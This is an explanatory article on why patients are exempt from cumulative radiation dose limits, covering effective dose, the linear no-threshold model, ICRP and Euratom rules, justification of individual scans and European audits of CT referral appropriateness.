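# Why patients are exempt from cumulative radiation dose limits

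## Radiation dose, its risks and who is subject to limits

Ionising radiation, which X-ray tubes and radioactive materials give off, carries enough energy to damage the DNA in living cells, and at high doses it kills them. Doctors use it to destroy tumours and to look inside the body, with ordinary X-rays or with computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional pictures from many X-ray measurements. Some staff at nuclear plants and hospitals are exposed to it at work, and everyone receives a little from rock, air and space. Most countries set a legal limit on the dose a worker may receive and a much lower one for members of the public, but they set none for patients. A doctor may lawfully order a patient's tenth CT scan if, like the first, it is worth doing and uses no more radiation than its purpose needs.

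These rules come largely from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded by a congress of radiologists in 1928. The ICRP cannot legislate, but nearly all national radiation regulations follow its recommendations. Its current general recommendations, Publication 103, date from 2007.

### Absorbed dose and effective dose

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), one joule per kilogram. Absorbed dose alone is a poor way to compare exposures, because different examinations irradiate different organs and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. The type of radiation also matters, because alpha particles and neutrons do more biological damage per joule than X-rays.

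Effective dose corrects for both complications. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection*, describe it as a doubly weighted average of the absorbed doses to the organs:

effective dose = sum over all tissues of (tissue weight × radiation weight × absorbed dose)

The radiation weight is 1 for X-rays and higher for alpha particles and neutrons. Each tissue weight represents an organ's share of the total expected harm when radiation reaches the whole body evenly, and the weights add up to 1. Lung, breast, stomach, colon and bone marrow each have a weight of 0.12, the thyroid and liver 0.04 each, and the skin and brain 0.01 each. Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv), but usually given in millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. If X-rays deliver 10 milligray to the lungs and nothing anywhere else, the effective dose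 is 0.12 × 10, or 1.2 mSv. If every organ received 10 milligray, the effective dose would be 10 mSv.

*Dosimetric quantities and effective dose in medical imaging* (Vano, Frija and colleagues, 2021) lists typical dose values from Germany, where natural background radiation gives each person about 2.1 mSv a year. The table below adds a range for head CT from Harrison and colleagues, who sort examinations only into broad bands.

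| Exposure | Typical effective dose | Time to receive as much from natural background |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.02 mSv | 3 days |
| CT of the head | 1 to 10 mSv | 6 months to 5 years |
| CT of the chest | 5.1 mSv | 2.4 years |
| CT of the abdomen and pelvis | 11 mSv | 5.2 years |

An abdominal CT therefore delivers about 550 times the effective dose of a chest X-ray. The figures are rough estimates that do not account for a patient's sex, age or build, and Vano and colleagues warn that the uncertainty may exceed a factor of five.

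### Two kinds of harm

Radiation injures people in two ways, which call for different kinds of protection.

Tissue reactions, such as skin burns, cataracts and bone marrow failure, occur when radiation kills or disables a critical number of cells in a tissue. If fewer cells are affected, the tissue keeps working and the person notices nothing. A tissue reaction therefore has a threshold dose, above which the injury worsens as the dose rises. ICRP judges that no tissue suffers a clinically relevant loss of function at absorbed doses up to about 100 milligray, whether received all at once or in repeated yearly portions. A single CT scan normally delivers well under this dose, but long X-ray-guided operations on the heart or blood vessels can deliver enough to injure the skin.

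The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Harrison and colleagues give a threshold of around 0.5 Gy for cataracts and circulatory disease, lower than ICRP had assumed in 2007, but add that some of the data fit a curve with no threshold.

Stochastic effects, mainly cancer, occur by chance. ICRP also includes heritable disease, although nobody has found direct evidence that irradiated parents have more children with such disease. A higher dose makes these effects more likely but not more severe.

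Regulators can prevent tissue reactions by keeping doses below the thresholds. If every dose carries some risk of cancer, no limit above zero can eliminate that risk, and ICRP aims instead to reduce it as far as is reasonably achievable.

### The linear no-threshold model

The assumption that every dose does carry some risk is the linear no-threshold model. As a formula it is very short:

risk = *a* × dose

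The risk is the added lifetime probability of harm, chiefly cancer, and *a* is a constant. ICRP's rounded value for *a* is 5% per sievert for fatal cancer. At that value, one millisievert corresponds to an added risk of about 1 in 20,000, and an 11 mSv abdominal CT to about 1 in 1,800. Under the formula, each further millisievert adds the same risk regardless of earlier doses, which justifies adding up doses from different sources and dates.

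Most of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers have followed for decades. Excess cancer rises roughly in proportion to absorbed dose over a range that begins somewhere between 50 and 100 milligray and extends to a few gray. Most single scans deliver doses below that range, where any excess is too small for the studies to distinguish reliably from the many cancers that occur anyway. To estimate the risk at low doses, ICRP extends the line to zero and halves its slope, because it judges that radiation does less damage per unit of dose when it comes in small amounts or slowly. It calls the factor of two a "broad whole number judgement".

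The model is a convention for managing risk, and the evidence for it is good at higher doses but much weaker at the doses of a single scan. ICRP considers the model scientifically plausible and prudent, but doubts that anyone will produce data that settle whether it holds at low doses. The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold below which radiation causes no cancer. The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed the epidemiology in 2018 and found no alternative more pragmatic or prudent for radiation protection.

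The 5% is also an average over both sexes and all ages, and effective dose is likewise calculated for a "Reference Person", whom ICRP constructs from standard male and female bodies. Actual risks vary widely around the average. Harrison and colleagues tabulate the estimated lifetime cancer cases per 100 people if each received one gray to the whole body. The figure is 18.5 for girls under ten and 3.2 for women in their sixties, compared with 11.5 and 1.9 for males of the same ages.

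For this reason, ICRP stated in 2007 that effective dose should not be used for "detailed specific retrospective investigations of individual exposure and risk". Its 2021 report is slightly more permissive and accepts effective dose as an "approximate indicator of possible risk" if the user considers age and sex. Vano and colleagues put the uncertainty in the cancer risk at a factor of three in either direction even for a reference patient, and it is larger for an actual patient. A cumulative effective dose, which sums the effective doses from a patient's scans over a stated period, has all of this imprecision too.

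### Three categories of exposure and three principles

ICRP sorts exposures into three categories. Occupational exposure is the radiation workers receive on the job from sources that their management can reasonably be held responsible for. This includes the exposure of airline crews but not of frequent flyers. Medical exposure is mainly that of patients during diagnosis and treatment, but it also covers relatives who knowingly accept some radiation while caring for a patient, and volunteers in medical research. Public exposure covers all other exposures.

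The categories classify exposures, so one person can come under all three. A radiographer who has a CT scan for abdominal pain receives a medical exposure, and the 11 mSv from that scan does not count towards her limit as a worker.

Three principles govern radiation protection. Justification requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. Optimisation requires those responsible to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Doses may therefore remain above the lowest possible level, because the drawbacks of reducing them further may outweigh the benefits. The third principle, the dose limit, caps the total dose that one person receives from all regulated sources over a given period.

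Justification and optimisation apply to a source of radiation, such as a reactor, a scanner or a type of procedure, while a dose limit applies to a person. Of these principles, only the dose limit requires somebody to keep a running total of a person's dose. Because the system sets no dose limit for patients, their protection depends on judgements about individual procedures.

### The limits for workers and the public

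*Dose limits*, a page of ICRP's online encyclopaedia, ICRPaedia, lists the current limits. The effective-dose limits are meant to keep the risk of cancer tolerable, and the limits for single organs are meant to prevent tissue reactions.

| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 1 mSv a year |
| Lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 15 mSv a year |
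| Skin | 500 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year |
| Hands and feet | 500 mSv a year | no separate limit |

Natural background radiation does not count towards any of these limits. Once a worker declares that she is pregnant, the fetus should receive no more than about 1 mSv during the rest of the pregnancy. The eye dose limit for workers was 150 mSv a year until ICRP revised its view of cataracts.

Medical doses are large compared with these numbers. One abdominal CT delivers eleven times the annual public limit for regulated sources, and five in a year would deliver 55 mSv, more than the single-year maximum for a worker.

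The dose allowance renews every five years. A worker who receives 50 mSv in one year must average no more than 12.5 mSv over the other four to stay within the five-year limit of 100 mSv. ICRP refers to "defined" five-year periods, so a regulator can use fixed blocks of years instead of a moving window. ICRP recommends no lifetime limit. Someone who received 20 mSv every year from the age of 18 to 65 would accumulate 940 mSv without exceeding the limits. With ICRP's coefficient for adults of working age, 4.2% per sievert, that corresponds to a nominal lifetime harm of about 4%. National authorities set the binding limits, and ICRP leaves them some room to differ.

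ICRP once limited accumulated dose, and it lowered its dose limits as the idea of a safe threshold lost support. Its first recommendations, in 1928, protected medical staff by restricting their working hours, and ICRP now estimates that they permitted about 1,000 mSv a year. By 1954, evidence of excess cancers among American radiologists and the first sign of excess leukaemia among the bomb survivors had weakened support for a threshold. In 1956 the Commission set weekly and accumulated limits equivalent to 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public. It cut the public limit to 1 mSv in 1985. In 1990, after the survivor studies had raised the estimate of risk, it reduced the workers' limit to the present average of 20 mSv a year.

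The model has no threshold separating safe doses from dangerous ones, so each of these numbers depends on a judgement about how much risk a society should accept, as ICRP acknowledges.

### The words that exempt patients

Publication 103 states the exemption in the dose-limit principle itself. The limits apply to a person's total dose from regulated sources "in planned exposure situations other than medical exposure of patients". A planned situation is one in which somebody deliberately introduces and operates a source, so the limits would otherwise cover hospital radiology. According to ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007), patients are exempt because limits on their doses would often do more harm than good.

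ICRP exempts patients from dose limits, and it also relaxes the limits for informed volunteers who carry out urgent rescues in an emergency and for adults who care for someone being treated with radioactive drugs.

The exemption reaches national law by two main routes. The first is the international Basic Safety Standards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues, several United Nations bodies jointly sponsor, and many governments use as a model for national rules. The IAEA's governing body has decided that the Standards must take ICRP's recommendations into account, and the Standards state, "Dose limits do not apply to medical exposures." The second is the European Union's Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which requires member states to base their legal regimes on justification, optimisation and dose limitation. Article 5 requires that the sum of a person's doses stay within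 the occupational or public limits, but it also states, "Dose limits shall not apply to medical exposures." It still requires each patient's dose to be optimised, consistent with the medical purpose.

The exemption is much older than either text, though it is hard to date exactly. It was in place by 1977, when ICRP's Publication 26, which first set out the three principles as a system, covered medical exposure and the limits under a separate heading. The exemption is probably about a decade older than that, because ICRP's general recommendations first included the protection of patients in 1966, and descriptions of its limits that seem to date from the next few years already exclude doses from medical procedures.

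## Why a dose limit would harm patients

ICRP's case against limiting patients' doses starts from the fact that the person at risk is also the person who benefits. ICRP sets out the case at length in the draft of Publication 105, *Radiological Protection in Medicine*, that it circulated in January 2007. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The patient bears the risk of a medical exposure and also receives its benefit.
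2. The patient's illness is often a greater danger than the radiation.
3. The right dose depends on the medical purpose. If the dose is too low, the scan is unreadable or the treatment fails.
4. A fixed ceiling takes no account of the illness or the purpose, so it would sometimes forbid an exposure that does more good than harm.
5. Justification and optimisation already protect patients from needless exposures and excessive doses.
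6. Patients should therefore have no dose limit.

A dose limit could harm patients by denying them procedures they need for a dangerous illness. The usual reason for a limit also does not apply, because patients benefit from the exposure. ICRP considers limits inappropriate for patients "provided that the doses have been properly justified" and are optimised to suit the medical purpose.

ICRP's publications differ on how likely a limit is to do more harm than good. The final Publication 105 still says it "often" would, but Publication 103, from the same year, says only that it "may", by making diagnosis or treatment less effective. ICRP gives no estimate for either statement. Governments have nonetheless adopted the reasoning. For example, *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, explains that patients are exempt because a limit could keep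 them from tests or treatment they need.

### Patients and workers

A worker's dose is a by-product of the job, so an employer can reduce it by adding shielding or shortening the time spent near a source, without stopping the work. Patients are exposed deliberately, because the X-rays that carry the risk also make the image. Past a certain point, a radiographer cannot reduce the dose without losing information that the doctor asked for.

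Workers also get no medical benefit from their exposure. In the 2024 revision of *Proper Use of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients Undergoing Medical Imaging*, a set of answers for health professionals, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) calls this the primary reason for limiting workers' doses. Regulators set occupational limits so that radiation work is about as risky as other jobs that people regard as safe.

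Workers also benefit from the work that exposes them to radiation, because their employers pay them for it. But a worker who reaches the dose limit can move to other duties while a colleague finishes the job, whereas nobody else can have a scan on a patient's behalf.

Dose limits for workers and the public also serve fairness. ICRP's *Information for healthcare providers* describes the usual system as a balance between utilitarian policies, which seek the best total result, and deontological safeguards, which protect each individual whatever the total. Without such safeguards, a nuclear plant might choose the cheapest way to make a repair even if it exposed a few people to high doses for the benefit of thousands of electricity customers. A limit on each person's dose prevents this. When the same patient bears the risk and receives the benefit, she is not being sacrificed for others, and a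 limit could only deny her worthwhile care.

AAPM adds that doctors make decisions about drugs and surgery in the same way. They consider whether an operation is worth its risk to the patient, even if the patient has had several before.

### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy is the clearest example of a treatment that a general dose limit would rule out. Doctors typically deliver tens of gray to kill a tumour's cells, hundreds of times the 100 milligray below which the ICRP expects no tissue to lose function.

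The margin for error is small in both directions. ICRP warns that exceeding the planned dose by more than 10% usually brings an unacceptably high risk of severe or fatal complications, while too low a dose leaves the cancer uncured. It considers an ineffective dose unjustified because the patient has taken the risk without being cured.

A regulator could, however, cap the dose from diagnostic scans without limiting radiotherapy, much as radiotherapists already limit the dose to healthy organs near a tumour but not to the tumour itself. The case against capping scans therefore has to rest on what patients would lose by missing a scan.

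### A patient close to an imagined cap

Suppose a country capped each patient's cumulative effective dose at 100 mSv, and a patient who had already received 95 mSv arrived at hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in a lung artery. The usual test is a chest CT with an injected dye that makes the arteries visible. It delivers about 10 mSv, according to *Four-Year Cumulative Radiation Exposure in Patients Undergoing Computed Tomography Angiography*. The scan would take her to 105 mSv, so the cap would forbid it.

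At ICRP's nominal risk of 5% per sievert, a 10 mSv dose adds about a 1 in 2,000 risk of fatal cancer. *IR(ME)R* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guide to the British regulations of that name, similarly puts the lifetime cancer risk from a CT scan between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for patients aged 30 to 60. Any cancer would probably appear years later.

The clot is a more immediate danger. *Effects of oral anticoagulant therapy in patients with pulmonary diseases* cites research that put the death rate of untreated acute embolism as high as 25%. That is 500 times the cancer risk, but the comparison is unfair to the cap, because most patients who have this scan turn out to have no clot and treatment does not save everyone who has one. In *High-Pitch CT Pulmonary Angiography in Third Generation Dual-Source CT*, scans confirmed an embolism in 11 of 47 suspected cases, or 23%. *Clinical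 Characteristics, Risk Factors, and Outcomes of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* reports that 5.5% of patients who received anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing, still died of the embolism within 30 days. If the patient receives treatment only when a scan finds a clot, then:

deaths averted per scan = chance of a clot × (death rate untreated − death rate treated)

= 0.23 × (0.25 − 0.055) ≈ 0.045

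The scan therefore averts about one death for every 22 patients scanned, which is about 90 times the cancer risk it adds.

The 25% is the weakest number in this calculation. It is hard to measure again because doctors consider it unethical to leave patients untreated. *Does anticoagulation needed for distally located incidental pulmonary thromboembolism* recounts that the only randomised trial to do so ended early when many more of the untreated patients died. The study that supplied the 5.5% also followed 25 patients who could not take anticoagulants. Ten died within 30 days, but only two of the 25 (8%) died from the embolism. Two deaths are too few to give a reliable rate, and people who cannot take these drugs differ from other patients in ways that affect their survival. If the true death rate without treatment were 8%, the scan would still avert about one death for every 170 patients,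 a rate about 12 times its cancer risk.

Doctors who could not order the CT scan might use an older nuclear-medicine scan, which also involves radiation, or give anticoagulants on suspicion alone. In a group like the 47 above, treating everyone would expose about three patients in four to the risk of serious bleeding for no benefit. The harm from the cap is the difference in outcomes between CT and the best alternative, which is smaller than the calculated harm and varies between patients and hospitals. AAPM cautions that a doctor who swaps one test for another because of past dose may overlook how well each test performs, whether the equipment is available and whether the patient can safely have the test.

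The cap would also have arbitrary effects, because whether the patient got her diagnosis would depend on which scanner the hospital had bought. The median dose on the newer scanner used for the 47 patients was 4.0 mSv. A scan at that dose would bring her total to 99 mSv, which the cap would allow.

A regulator could add an exception for emergencies, which would let this patient have her scan. But someone would have to judge whether the benefit of each exceptional scan outweighed its risk, and the principle of justification already requires that judgement for every scan. ICRP's argument is strong against a limit that nobody may exceed, but much weaker against a threshold that only prompts a doctor to reconsider the scan.

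### People who benefit less from the dose

If patients are exempt because they benefit from their own exposure, people who benefit less should be protected more strictly. They mostly are, often through a dose constraint, which is a ceiling that staff use when planning the dose from one source. Unlike a limit, a constraint can lawfully be exceeded if no reasonable precaution would keep the dose below it.

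Pregnancy is a difficult case because the fetus is also exposed. The dose limit that protects a pregnant worker's fetus does not apply to a pregnant patient's. ICRP reasons that if a pregnant patient needs a diagnostic examination, going without it almost always puts her at greater risk than the radiation poses to the fetus. This weighs the mother's benefit against the fetus's risk, although the fetus also depends on her survival. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a pregnant woman with a suspected lung clot for whom CT is the right test. The staff explain the risks to her and the fetus, including the risk of not scanning, and she agrees to the scan.

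Carers and comforters may include a parent who holds a child still during an X-ray, or someone who nurses a spouse after treatment with radioactive iodine. They benefit because they want the patient to do well, but they receive no diagnosis or treatment themselves. ICRP suggests a constraint of 5 mSv for each episode of treatment instead of a dose limit. It wants hospitals to apply the constraint flexibly, because a higher dose may be reasonable for the parents of a very sick child. Young children, and visitors who provide no care, remain under the public limit of 1 mSv a year.

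Dose constraints for carers differ between jurisdictions. In New South Wales, Australia, the EPA's *Protection of carers and comforters in medical radiation exposure* sets constraints of 1 mSv per diagnostic examination and 5 mSv per course of treatment, and requires staff to document the carer's consent. *Guidance on Dose Constraints for Carers and Comforters* (2020), from Ireland's health-care regulator, HIQA, sets 3 mSv per event for most adults and 15 mSv for those over 60, whose risk per unit of dose is lower. Pregnant women and children should not normally act as carers, but if a pregnant woman must, her constraint is 0.3 mSv per event. A hospital that exceeds a constraint must notify HIQA.

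Whether someone counts as a carer or a member of the public can depend on consent. In another of the Royal College of Radiologists' examples, a father stays with his two-year-old during a kidney scan that uses a radioactive tracer. The staff explain the dose he will receive and he accepts it, so he is a carer. The mother looks after the child at home for the rest of the day, but nobody has given her the chance to agree to a dose, so for radiation purposes she is a member of the public.

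Research volunteers may gain nothing at all. HIQA distinguishes patients who benefit from the exposure, for whom there is no constraint, from healthy volunteers and patients who take part without direct benefit. An ethics committee must approve a dose constraint for each project that exposes people who will not benefit, and the permissible dose rises with the value of the research to society:

| Dose to the volunteer | Approximate risk of harm | Benefit to society needed |
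|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 mSv | 1 in a million or less | Minor; the study may only add to knowledge |
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 in 100,000 | Knowledge that should lead to a health benefit |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | Direct help in diagnosing, curing or preventing disease |
| Over 10 mSv | More than 1 in 1,000 | Usually saving lives, or preventing or easing serious disease |

For volunteers over 50, a committee may multiply these doses by five to ten, and for children it should divide them by two or three. A hospital may routinely give a patient an 11 mSv abdominal CT, but the same scan would fall in the top band if a volunteer had it purely for research. HIQA describes the risk in that band as verging on unacceptable if the exposure continues or recurs.

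Healthy people who undergo screening might benefit, but most do not have the disease being tested for. No dose limit applies to them, but a stricter test of justification gives them extra protection. In the United Kingdom, a national committee reviews the evidence on whether a screening programme does more good than harm before ministers adopt it. A person without symptoms can also arrange a private check, such as a CT scan of the heart arteries for a 60-year-old smoker with a family history of heart disease. The practitioner must then weigh the benefit against the risk and pay particular attention to guidelines from medical and scientific bodies.

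Repetition matters more in screening, because a healthy person can have the same scan every year. ICRP gives the example of a 45-year-old who starts having an annual whole-body CT and continues for 30 years. At 10 to 100 milligray per scan, the total is 300 to 3,000 milligray, a range in which studies have observed extra cancers. At the nominal risk of 5% per sievert, even 300 milligray corresponds to an added risk of fatal cancer of about 1.5%, though the risk is lower for people exposed later in life. The benefit of starting annual screening therefore has to be large enough to justify the total dose from the whole series of scans.

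British rules require hospitals to set dose constraints for carers and for volunteers who will not benefit, but not for people having non-medical imaging, which the rules define as having no direct health benefit to the person exposed. Examples include a chest X-ray for a visa, a medical check for a commercial diver and a scan to support an insurance claim. For these, hospitals have to set only benchmark doses for each type of examination, where practicable, and these do not cap an individual's dose. A health professional must still justify each exposure, taking earlier images into account, and staff must keep the dose low, perhaps by taking fewer views.

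The purpose of a scan can be enough to determine whether it counts as medical. When border officers suspect that a traveller has swallowed packets of drugs, a CT scan to find them is non-medical unless the traveller has symptoms that the packets might explain. A woman who has a kidney test before donating a kidney to her father is in the same category as the smoker who wants his heart checked, even though the test mainly benefits her father.

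### Reliance on good judgement and consent

The argument depends on a competent person weighing each exposure and the patient genuinely agreeing to it. ICRP gives reasons to doubt both. Imaging can be a major source of income for hospitals and clinics, and ICRP acknowledges that this may encourage more referrals than good medicine requires. Doctors also order some scans to protect themselves against malpractice claims, and these may benefit the patient only marginally. The person scanned is still legally a patient and has no dose limit, even if most of the benefit goes to the doctor or the clinic.

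Even honest doctors find the benefit of a diagnostic test very hard to measure. A chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, for example, may increase the doctor's confidence more than it helps the patient recover. ICRP names mammography as one of the few examinations studied well enough to allow a reasonable comparison of costs and benefits.

Patients usually give written consent to radiotherapy, but they receive little information before a chest X-ray. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts posters and leaflets as a way to inform patients about low-dose examinations, and an unconscious accident victim cannot be informed at all. A patient who does not know that a scan carries a risk has not really chosen to accept that risk.

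ICRP answers the objection by giving doctors final responsibility for the exposure. It says they should be trained in radiation protection and should check whether the information they want already exists. It also condemns referral for profit as contrary to medical ethics. These standards don't establish how often doctors' decisions to scan meet them.

A dose limit would be a poor way to prevent bad imaging decisions because it is based on a patient's total dose, not the reason for each scan. A patient could reach a 100 mSv limit through scans she never needed and then be refused the one that would have found a clot. AAPM recommends checking whether earlier images already provide the needed information. If a patient had an adequate head CT at one hospital that morning, a second hospital that can see the images may have no reason to repeat it, whatever her total dose.

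A cap might still prevent some needless scans, because doctors would want to save part of a patient's allowance for later emergencies. Whether this benefit would outweigh the harm from refused scans depends on how many scans are needless and how many patients come near the cap. The more often patients undergo scans that mainly benefit someone else, the more they resemble the workers and volunteers whose doses ICRP limits.

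## Justification: how a single scan is approved

Justification determines whether a patient is exposed to radiation at all, so the IAEA calls it the "gatekeeper" in its safety guide on medical uses of radiation.

In the European Union, a medical exposure must show a "sufficient net benefit". This means weighing the benefits to the patient and to society against the harm the exposure might do to the patient, and considering alternatives that use less radiation or none. *The concepts of justification and optimisation*, a report from the PrISMA consortium's EU-funded project, identifies this test, set out in Article 55 of the Euratom directive, as the legal basis for justification decisions in Europe.

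### The three levels

ICRP divides justification into three levels. The first concerns whether the proper use of radiation in medicine does more good than harm, and ICRP takes for granted that it does.

At the second level, health authorities and professional bodies judge whether a specific procedure is justified for a specific purpose in patients generally, such as a chest X-ray for people with certain symptoms. They should review that judgement as evidence accumulates, and the IAEA wants procedures that are no longer justified to stop being used. The judgement can differ between countries because disease rates and resources vary.

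The complaint matters at this level because the same scan can be worthwhile for one group and wasteful for another. In *Cost–Risk–Benefit Analysis in Diagnostic Radiology*, Moores (2016) considers a hypothetical test on 10,000 people that correctly identifies 90% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it.

| Result among 10,000 people | If 30% have the disease | If 1% have the disease |
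|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 2,700 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 300 | 10 |
| False alarms | 700 | 990 |
| Cancers caused, at 10 mSv per scan | about 6 | about 6 |

The radiation does the same harm in both groups, but the second has eleven false alarms for every case found. Each false alarm may lead to more scans, a biopsy or an unnecessary operation. In both groups wrong results far outnumber radiation-induced cancers, so a doctor who considered only the radiation would miss most of the possible harm.

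The third level is the decision about an individual patient. The current edition of the Basic Safety Standards, the IAEA's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), lists five matters to take into account:

- the appropriateness of the request
- the urgency of the procedure
- the characteristics of the exposure, such as how much radiation it involves
- the characteristics of the patient
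- relevant information from the patient's previous radiological procedures

The Standards ask for particular care if the patient is a child, pregnant or breast-feeding.

Under ICRP's guidance, a doctor usually needs no further justification for a simple procedure that has already been justified at the second level for the patient's symptoms. For complex, high-dose procedures, ICRP calls for an individual assessment that covers the expected dose, the alternatives and any earlier or planned examinations.

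### Who makes the decision

The Standards call for consultation between the referrer, who asks for the scan, and a practitioner, usually a radiologist, who takes responsibility for the exposure. The referrer knows the patient's history, and the radiologist knows what each test can show. The IAEA therefore regards a referral as a request for a professional opinion, which the radiologist may decline, rather than an order.

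In many countries, a radiographer follows guidelines to approve routine and low-dose examinations on the radiologist's behalf, and refers doubtful requests to the radiologist. Radiologists take the lead on the small share of examinations that are complex or involve higher doses. National law determines who is ultimately responsible.

Some doctors, including dentists and cardiologists, decide that a patient needs imaging and then carry it out themselves. The IAEA accepts this practice, known as self-referral, in several specialties, but it means there is no second opinion on whether the imaging is needed.

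Practice is looser than the Standards suggest. Foley, Bly and colleagues (2022) surveyed radiation regulators and radiology societies for *Justification of CT practices across Europe* and received 51 replies from 30 countries. Only 47% reported that a medical practitioner justifies each CT scan in advance.

### Referral guidelines and scoring software

Referral guidelines match clinical situations to tests. The Royal College of Radiologists has published its guidelines, now called iRefer, since 1989, and the eighth edition covers 270 common situations. The American College of Radiology publishes Appropriateness Criteria, for which expert panels review the evidence and rate the possible tests for each situation. The European Society of Radiology adapted these criteria for its software, iGuide, whose 2021 edition covered more than 2,300 situations.

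A doctor who uses iGuide enters the patient's complaint, and the software looks up the matching situation and shows a score for each test. A score of 7 to 9 means the test is fully appropriate, 4 to 6 partially appropriate, and 1 to 3 inappropriate. Each score is the panel's judgment of how appropriate the test is for a typical patient with that complaint.

The PrISMA consortium cautions against equating "appropriate" with "justified". Guidelines may not account for how urgent the case is, which scanners are available locally or what is unusual about the patient. A high appropriateness score is good evidence that a scan is justified, but the referrer and radiologist still have to decide.

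### One request followed through

Suppose a 35-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with severe pain in her left side. The doctor suspects a kidney stone and considers a low-dose CT scan. The IAEA gives referrers five questions to ask before they send a request:

1. Has it already been done?
2. Is it needed, in the sense that the result would change the patient's treatment?
3. Is it needed now?
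4. Is it the best test for the clinical question?
5. Has the referrer explained the problem to the radiologist?

*Imaging Referrals under IRMER 2017* (2024), a staff poster from the English hospital trust United Lincolnshire Hospitals, lists much the same questions. It also states that the law requires enough patient-specific clinical information for someone else to justify the exposure. "Abdominal pain, please scan" would not be enough. A useful request would include the sudden pain on one side, any earlier stones and the question of whether a stone is blocking the kidney.

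If the software gives low-dose CT a high score and the radiographer finds nothing unusual, the scan goes ahead. But if the radiographer finds that another hospital scanned her the previous day, the images clearly show a stone, and nothing has changed since, the radiologist should refuse the new scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Vetting (triaging) and cancellation of inappropriate radiology requests* (2021) advises explaining a refusal to the referrer, who may have more information or make a better request next time.

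If she turns out to be pregnant, the balance changes, and the IAEA requires the scan to be justified again, even if it has already been approved. The radiologist might suggest ultrasound instead or, for other complaints, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Neither uses ionising radiation.

Approval also lapses if the procedure changes. In an IAEA example involving this same complaint, a doctor has justified a low-dose CT, but staff then find that they need a higher-dose scan with an injected dye to answer the question. They have to review the justification before going ahead, because the earlier decision covered a smaller dose.

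### What audits have found

The largest multinational audit of this system is EU-JUST-CT, which the European Commission funded and the European Society of Radiology led. *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe* (Singer, Saban and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 2022, 125 centres in seven countries supplied the referrals, 6,734 in total, for every CT scan they had performed over one or two working days. Two radiologists from a different region of the same country independently scored each referral with iGuide, and a third settled disagreements. The radiologists could score 5,899 of the referrals.

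| | Fully appropriate | Partially appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (highest) | 86% | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| Seven-country average | 75% | about 17% | 8.2% |
| Greece (lowest) | 58% | 26.5% | 15.6% |

Singer and colleagues conclude that a quarter of the scans were not justified. This counts every partially appropriate scan as a failure, which is harsh because a doctor may have good reasons for ordering a scan with a middling score. Only 8% fall into the stricter category, and even that includes some scans for which the auditors found no match in iGuide, which had no entries for COVID-19 or for the follow-up of certain cancers.

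The audit may also overstate how well the system works. About 9.5% of the referrals had too little clinical information to score. If these count as failures too, only about two-thirds of the scans could be shown to be justified. The sample also included only scans that had gone ahead, so it doesn't show how many requests radiologists had refused.

Earlier national audits found a higher share of inappropriate scans. Bouëtté, Karoussou-Schreiner and colleagues (2019) judged 39% of CT requests inappropriate in *National audit on the appropriateness of CT and MRI examinations in Luxembourg*. Boris Brkljacic, who led EU-JUST-CT, cites a Swedish audit of 13,075 CT and MRI referrals that found 37% of the CT referrals inappropriate. The comparable figure in the newer audit is 25%, not 8%, because both earlier figures include every request judged less than fully appropriate.

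Patients who get an inappropriate CT scan often should have had a different test instead. When a scan in the European audit scored below 7, the auditors found a better test in the guidelines 89% of the time. In four of the seven countries, this was most often MRI. In other cases it was an ordinary X-ray or a different CT scan, so the better test would have changed the patient's radiation dose without eliminating it.

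Radiologists also disagree about the same request. In the European audit, one scorer rated a referral appropriate and the other rated it inappropriate in 3% of cases in Estonia and Finland but 14% in Greece. *Quality of referrals and adherence to guidelines for adult patients* (2025) examined CT referrals for head injuries in Norway. On average, 82% of the referrals satisfied at least one of the radiologists who rated them, but all the raters accepted only 41% and unanimously rejected none. In most disagreements, one radiologist accepted the referral and another wanted more information. Some of the scans that an audit labels inappropriate may therefore be justified but poorly explained in the referral.

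### Why poor requests get through

The simplest failure is a referral that lacks information. Singer and colleagues point out that nobody can justify a scan if the referral gives no reason for it, yet hospitals had performed every scan in their sample. The share of referrals that the auditors could not score ranged from 0.3% in Finland to 27% in Slovenia, although the Slovenian figure also includes referrals for complaints that iGuide did not list.

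The radiographer is the last person who can stop a bad request. In *Justification of radiographic examinations*, a review of Australian practice, Vom and Williams (2017) describe radiographers who are reluctant to challenge doctors because of the medical hierarchy. The college of radiologists in Australia and New Zealand opposed letting radiographers justify exposures. A radiographer may therefore carry out a request even after noticing that it makes little sense.

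Guidelines help only if doctors use them, and just 13% of respondents in the survey by Foley and colleagues thought they were in daily use. *Evaluating Adherence to iRefer Guidelines and Barriers to Implementation* (2026) reports that inappropriate referrals fell in some early studies after British general practitioners received printed guidance. It also describes a trial of iGuide software that randomly assigned 26 hospital departments in Germany. The software did not significantly reduce the share of inappropriate requests, and few doctors changed an order even after learning that it was inappropriate.

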